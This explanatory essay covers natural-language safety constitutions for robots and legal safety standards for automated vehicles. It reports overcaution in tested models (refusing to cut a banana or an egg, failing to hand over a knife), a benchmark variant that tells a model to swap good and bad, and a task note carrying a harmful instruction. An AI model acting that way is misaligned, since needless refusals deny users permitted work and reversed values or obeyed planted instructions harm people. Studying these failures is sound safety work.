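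Conventional safety software limits force, speed and distance, but these limits do not help with hazards that depend on what the objects are. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *LEASH* (2026) that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Google DeepMind calls protection against such hazards *semantic safety*. It gives the robot's AI model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives with each request.

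Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write the rules:

1. They start with a photograph of an ordinary home or office scene, taken by a robot or by a person with a head-mounted camera.
2. One model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another paints it into the picture.
3. The first model invents several situations for the picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. One is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
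4. A model goes through thousands of such rules and keeps a new one only if it adds something and does not conflict with those already kept.
5. For each rule, a model looks for a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

The last step resembles van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis, but a language model replaces the engineers. The researchers illustrate it with the novelist Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human. A robot surgeon could not make a cut under that law, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm. People are supposed to review and edit the result before any robot uses it.

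The researchers also built a test called the ASIMOV benchmark, partly from the edited pictures and partly from American hospitals' injury reports. It describes or shows a scene, gives an instruction, and asks the model whether the instruction is undesirable or, if there is a constitution, whether it violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements. In a second version of the test, the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution, to imitate a model that someone has tampered with. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

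| Rules | Length (characters) | Normal model | Model told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. But the rules add only four points for a normal model, and Asimov's three one-sentence laws do nearly as well as 300,000 characters of rules. Most of the judgement evidently comes from the model. The rules matter much more when the model's values have been reversed, although the comparison with no rules is not quite fair, because that model has to answer a different question. Amending the rules doesn't always help. After ten rounds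 of amendment, the average score of Asimov's laws had fallen from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

### Vague rules and common sense

In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Another generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision.

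In Jackson's terms, a rule such as "avoid harming living things" is a requirement, and nobody has written the specification for it. The model has to derive one in each situation from its own interpretation of "harm" and "living". As a result, natural-language rules cover many situations that engineers never thought of, but nobody can deduce from them what the robot will do. The rules can also conflict, and the generated lists, unlike a formal rulebook, have no fixed ranking to determine which rule takes priority. Sermanet and colleagues leave conflict detection largely to future work.

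They accept that no constitution is perfect and that the model needs common sense to interpret one, but they still see good reasons to write the rules down. A small, fast model may lack knowledge that a larger one has, and people can read and change a list of rules much more easily than a neural network. A factory, for example, could add a rule that the robot must freeze whenever someone is near, which would make it useless in a hospital. These are advantages of short constitutions, since hardly anyone will check one as long as a novel. A constitution with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3 per cent, so most of the text in a novel-length one adds very little to the score.

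The models did worse on limits that are precise enough for ordinary engineering. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with videos and with rules about a particular robot's body, such as a requirement to use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3 per cent of written scenarios, but GPT-5 scored 40 points lower on videos than on text. When asked to point at objects the robot could safely handle, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an accident was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is half as long as the 1.7 m robot takes to fall.

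Adding just 200 pictures with worked-through reasoning to a robotics model's training helped it stay within the physical limits, and it broke fewer of them than any of the other models. But Jindal and colleagues want AI systems eventually to meet standards such as IEC 61508, which grades how rarely a safety function may fail. The second of its four levels allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous use. If a robot made one safety judgement a minute and any error could injure someone, it would have to make fewer than one error in 60 million judgements. A benchmark with a few hundred questions is far too small to show that.

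### From judging a scene to acting in it

A robot may recognise a hazard when asked about it but do nothing about it while working. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined this by giving models two tests in the same simulated kitchens. In one, the model had to name the hazard. In the other, it had to choose actions for a household task and deal with the hazard on the way, for instance by taking a phone out of the sink before washing a knife there.

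In a sample of 100 scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5 per cent of the hazards but removed only 60.1 per cent, even with a written description of everything in view. Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 recognised 77.9 per cent and removed 45.7 per cent. When given only pictures, it recognised 41.5 per cent and removed 20.4 per cent. The researchers regard these results as a best case because they supplied the correct earlier actions at each step. Two later benchmarks, *CAPSafe* (2026) and *EmbodiSafety* (2026), also found that models judge risks better than they handle them. In CAPSafe, abstract safety guidelines helped only proprietary models, whereas examples of safe plans helped consistently.

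Google DeepMind has since moved its tests towards action with ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The benchmark measures whether the planning model refuses to send unsafe commands to the software that moves the robot, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The company's own terms, in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid safety-critical uses, including any where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which seems to cover much of what a 70 kg humanoid does near people.

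The best evidence that written rules can change what robots do comes from Zhu and colleagues, who let current general-purpose models control robot arms in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. In some tasks, the robot is asked to put a phone in water, a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the robot lifts a dumbbell towards it, or a note on the table contains a harmful instruction. They then added a written safety policy and a second, faster model that checks the task, each action, and any moment when the gripper opens or pours. They counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying milk over a power strip counted even if none spilled.

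| Model controlling the arm | Harmful simulated runs: alone | With policy and checks | Harmful physical runs, out of 13: alone | With policy and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 | 5 |

These are large improvements, and achieving them took less than 2 per cent more time for the two models Zhu and colleagues measured. The robots also completed more tasks safely, so they weren't simply refusing everything. The evidence from the physical arm is weak, because a robot that harms something in one run out of five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 13 runs without harm. The team did not test the policy without the checks, but its records suggest that both contributed,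 since the first check stopped about half of the unsafe simulated tasks and the planning model, which had read the policy, refused the rest.

The robot was safe near people partly because it failed to act. On the physical arm, none of the four better models managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife, with or without the added checks. Refusing to hand over a knife is tolerable in a new product, but a robot in a care home has to touch people all day, and its owner may be tempted to delete the rules that stop it from doing its job.

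A common response to all these failures is that language models should not be the only protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about the meaning of an action and lower-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. This division is sensible because a distance sensor can enforce a speed limit far more reliably than a model can, but only the model can distinguish a banana from a hand.

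For a humanoid, however, the layers need a consistent plan for what happens after a refusal. When a check blocks an action in Zhu and colleagues' system, the arm waits for a new plan. An arm bolted to a table can wait as long as necessary, but a humanoid halfway through a step with a pan of hot soup has to finish the step, and perhaps put the pan down, before it can safely wait. Simulated tests can easily miss this problem because the simulator resets the scene after each attempt, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) cautions that such resets do not demonstrate physical recovery. A rule that forbids an action therefore needs a safe state to go with it, and the model may have only a fraction of a second to choose one.

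## The careful and competent driver: legal standards and the evidence they need

Lawmakers, like the people who write constitutions for robots, cannot list every situation in advance. A law about school buses, floods and closed lanes, for example, would not have covered police tape lying on the ground in Phoenix. Lawmakers have therefore mostly set a standard of driving, usually that of a careful and competent human driver.

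Courts have long applied this idea to people. In Britain, a driver is guilty of careless driving if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, even in a situation that no legislator imagined. Applying such a standard to a machine keeps the manufacturer responsible when something happens that the rules don't list. However, nobody knows in advance exactly what the standard requires. It is a requirement in Jackson's terms, so somebody still has to write the specification.

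Lists also raise questions about where they should end. In May 2026, experts drafting new UN rules discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

### Three laws and their present status

The main British law is the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, and a draft UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general.

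| Law | Wording of the standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, section 2 | Safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | Passed, but section 2 is not yet in force |
| UN Regulation 157 | The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" | In force since 22 January 2021 |
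| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | Due for adoption at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object |

Section 2 of the British Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles "with a view to securing" that automated vehicles are as safe as careful drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would otherwise be. It does not directly require each vehicle to be that safe. The secretary must pay particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

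The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles. They mostly describe behaviour, such as adapting to the weather, responding safely to emergency services and driving only within the vehicle's design limits. The department set the standard at "equivalent to" careful drivers, not higher. Industry had told it that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure one, and the department thought going beyond the UN rules would delay the technology. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives a target of the second half of 2027 for the detailed legislation.

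Regulation 157 is much narrower. It applies on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed it allows was originally 60 km/h and rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties and amendments as recent as January 2026. In July, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA proposed another amendment, in *UN R157* (2026), on how manufacturers deal with traffic rules that differ between countries.

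The draft Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests. According to UNECE, it puts more weight on the maker's safety management, on monitoring after sale and on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. (UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in roughly a month.)

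A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that belong to a different treaty, including the United States and Canada. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that it has no legal force in Canada until the government adopts it in domestic law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US regulator NHTSA says that each signatory is expected to start its own adoption process and must explain in writing if it decides not to adopt the text.

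Neither new UN text sets the level of care expected of a careful and competent driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and does not presume that any one approach is better. American vehicle administrators also favour performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones, according to AAMVA (2026). This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but two manufacturers could assume drivers of quite different ability, and the approval authority would have to notice the difference. Similarly, two manufacturers can follow IEEE's standard on foreseeable behaviour while using different braking figures.

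### A model driver with set reaction times

Regulation 157 goes further and describes a careful driver with a numerical model. An annex gives guidance on three events: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out of the lane, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the modelled driver could have avoided a crash by braking, the crash counts as preventable.

For a cut-in, the model driver behaves as follows:

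- It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
- It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. (A cut-in counts as dangerous only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.)
- It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- Its braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, doing 40 km/h, starts to move across in front of it. The gap closes at 5.56 m/s, and the model driver uses it up like this:

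| Stage | Time (s) | Gap used (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.18 | 10.0 |

Under this model, the crash is preventable if the gap is more than 10 m when the other car strays out of its normal wander. At 9 m, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

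That does not excuse the automated car. The regulation's main text also says that the system must avoid any collision it can safely avoid, and the annex expects machines to prevent some crashes that people could not. There is also a binding rule for cut-ins, which applies from the moment the intruding car's tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid the crash whenever the time to collision exceeds

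v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. In the example this comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. If the other car is 1.8 m wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s between lanes 3.5 m wide, the 9 m gap has shrunk to 4.7 m by then. The system therefore has to avoid a crash that the model driver would have had.

The annex offers an alternative model driver who anticipates. At the speeds in the example, this driver reacts as soon as a car within about 42 m begins to move across, brakes gently at first, and avoids the 9 m cut-in as well. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes both models as ways to separate preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones. The regulation lets an assessor take guidance from either, so whether a crash counts as preventable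 can depend on the model.

With these numbers, an engineer can test the standard by simulating thousands of cut-ins and comparing the automated car with the model driver in each. But the published braking figures assume a road with excellent grip. The model also covers only three events, so engineers could not have used it to determine whether a careful driver would have entered the water in San Antonio.

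### Which human driver?

The choice of benchmark matters because drivers differ so much. The two Law Commissions that reviewed British law suggested three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a level of safety better overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points.

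The case for matching the average driver is that the average can be measured and anything better reduces crashes. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose these people drive a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of a careful driver, so a careful driver who switched to a car that matched the average would nearly double their risk of crashing.

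A careful driver is a better benchmark than a crash rate for judging a single event. A court or regulator can ask whether a careful driver would have passed that school bus, but can't answer the question from a crash rate. People also seem to think this way. In workshops for the department, participants described careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar definition for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

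The third option is to allow whatever reduces total harm. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than*, the head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Delay can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 360 people a year over 30 billion miles that driverless cars could drive instead. Driverless cars that were 20 per cent safer would prevent 72 of those deaths a year, so waiting three years for a version twice as safe as human drivers would result in 216 deaths that the first version would have prevented.

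But that calculation assumes that an early release doesn't delay the better version. If a few shocking crashes set it back by two years, the gain would disappear. Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. If car occupant deaths fell from 60 to 30 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, the total would fall by a quarter, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would be in more danger. The British draft addresses this by telling makers to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

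Britain's Act uses both a careful-driver standard and a goal of lower total harm. This seems the best arrangement, since a regulator needs the first to judge a vehicle and the second to judge the policy. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to make the roads safer. That is plausible, because most crashes involve human error, but an approval test samples only some behaviour. A Cruise car could have passed a long test of careful driving without revealing how it would behave with a person underneath it. Cheap driverless taxis might also increase traffic enough to cause more crashes, even if each mile became safer.

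### How many miles prove a car safe

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. One reason was that British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met such a target.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3, so at 95 per cent confidence the death rate is below

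3/n

A fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1 death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the American average in recent years. With one death, it must drive about 474 million miles.

Even a very good car may fail this test. If its true death rate is half the target, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. A maker can prove safety this way in reasonable time only if its cars are much safer than the target.

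The formula also assumes that the same system drove all n miles. Waymo's cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, judging by its recent totals. If Waymo released new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the bound would be 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, far too high to be useful.

Most of the software stays the same between versions, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. An analyst could give them less weight instead. If a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, 24 million of them on the present version, and each older mile counts as half, the effective distance is 162 million miles and the upper bound on the death rate is 1.9 per 100 million miles. It is hard to justify the choice of one half. For example, after the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, earlier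 miles were still good evidence about the brakes but not about how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users.

According to Bennett Jones, systems under the new UN rules may not rely on software that modifies itself in real time. This restriction helps with gathering evidence as well as with control, because if software changed itself every day, no single version would accumulate enough miles to show whether it was safe.

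### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the largest set of figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died in all that distance, the 3/n rule would only bound the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles. Less severe crashes are more common, so they say more. This is how the rates compare:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
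|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same cities and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

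A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). The researchers examined 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and found that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's cars were also 91 per cent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle.

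The two sets of results differ by city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction among the big cities where it started, while the IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustments for location and under-reporting probably account for some of the gap. In Austin, the IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The result means very little because human drivers would have had only about two crashes over that distance.

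There are several reasons for caution. Waymo calculates its own figures, although it uses public reports and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. The benchmarks exclude freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent.

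None of these objections comes close to accounting for an 82 per cent reduction in injuries. The more important limitation is that the benchmark is an average driver. The Department for Transport also takes the evidence as a sign that the cars do better than average drivers. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of an ideal driver who is never distracted or tired. This is closer to the legal standard, but the department cautions that definitions of such a driver vary.

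### Why a safe fleet still needs recalls

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, while average drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. Suppose the cars illegally pass five school buses a week, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. This would add about one injury every four years and raise the fleet's injury rate by about 0.2%. No crash statistic would show that increase, even if the cars illegally passed buses ten times as often as people do.

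The recall is still justified because it concerns a specific risk that the maker could remove, and a crash rate measures only the overall harm the cars do. A careful driver stops for a school bus, and a person with a spotless record still gets a ticket for driving past one. Avoiding crashes elsewhere does not protect these children, and the maker can usually fix the fault without losing that benefit.

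A dozen recalls do not show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, because nobody can recall human drivers for a shared fault. Recalls may also become more frequent as a company looks harder for defects. Crash rates are better evidence of whether the cars are safer than people, while judging whether they drive carefully in a given situation requires looking at how they behave there.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

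Crash rates and recalls describe the past, but a regulator also wants to know how much is left to discover. This is the problem of unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO's standard on functional insufficiency. *Good–Turing estimation* gives a partial answer using only a log of past surprises.

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 anomalies, meaning events that its engineers had not planned for, and has sorted them into kinds. Some kinds, such as double-parked lorries, appear hundreds of times. But 300 anomalies are the only one of their kind. The estimate of the probability that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is

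N₁/N = 300/2,000 = 15 per cent

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the total number of anomalies.

We can see why this works by removing one anomaly from the log and checking whether the other 1,999 include any of the same kind. If none do, the removed anomaly would have been new. Repeating this for each anomaly gives 300 new ones out of 2,000. If another 150 kinds had appeared exactly twice, the usual margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way.

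If the fleet logs an anomaly every 10,000 miles, it encounters a new kind about every 67,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would find about 60 new kinds a week at first. Most would be harmless. The estimate measures how often new kinds appear, not how dangerous they are.

The method assumes that anomalies are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities, that engineers sort them consistently, and that the log includes every one. If engineers put "flood in San Antonio" and "flood in Atlanta" under separate headings, they create two kinds of anomaly, each seen once, and the estimate rises. If fog hides a stopped lorry and the car does not detect a problem, the event never enters the log.

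Anomalies are not independent when one cause produces many of them. Suppose a power cut adds 1,500 stalled cars to the log, all of the same kind. The estimate falls from 15 per cent (300/2,000) to under 9 per cent (300/3,500). The fleet would look better prepared for surprises, even though nobody had learned anything about other kinds of anomaly. Engineers should therefore count such an event once.

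Changing conditions are harder to correct for, because they violate the assumption that the probabilities are fixed. A log from city streets can't be used to estimate what the cars will meet on freeways, and a log from Phoenix is little use for estimating what they will meet in snow. New software changes which events the car fails to predict, and people change their habits as they get used to driverless taxis. The 15 per cent is therefore an estimate only for next week, on the same roads and with the same software. Those conditions seldom hold for a company that expands into new cities every few months.

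The estimate is still useful because it can be tested against later data. If the chance of a new kind is 15 per cent, about 75 of the next 500 anomalies should be new, or slightly fewer because some of the new kinds will repeat. If 150 are new, either the conditions or the way anomalies are sorted has changed, and the company should find out which before it extends the service. Draft Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report on them, so a regulator could ask for this comparison separately for each city and software version.
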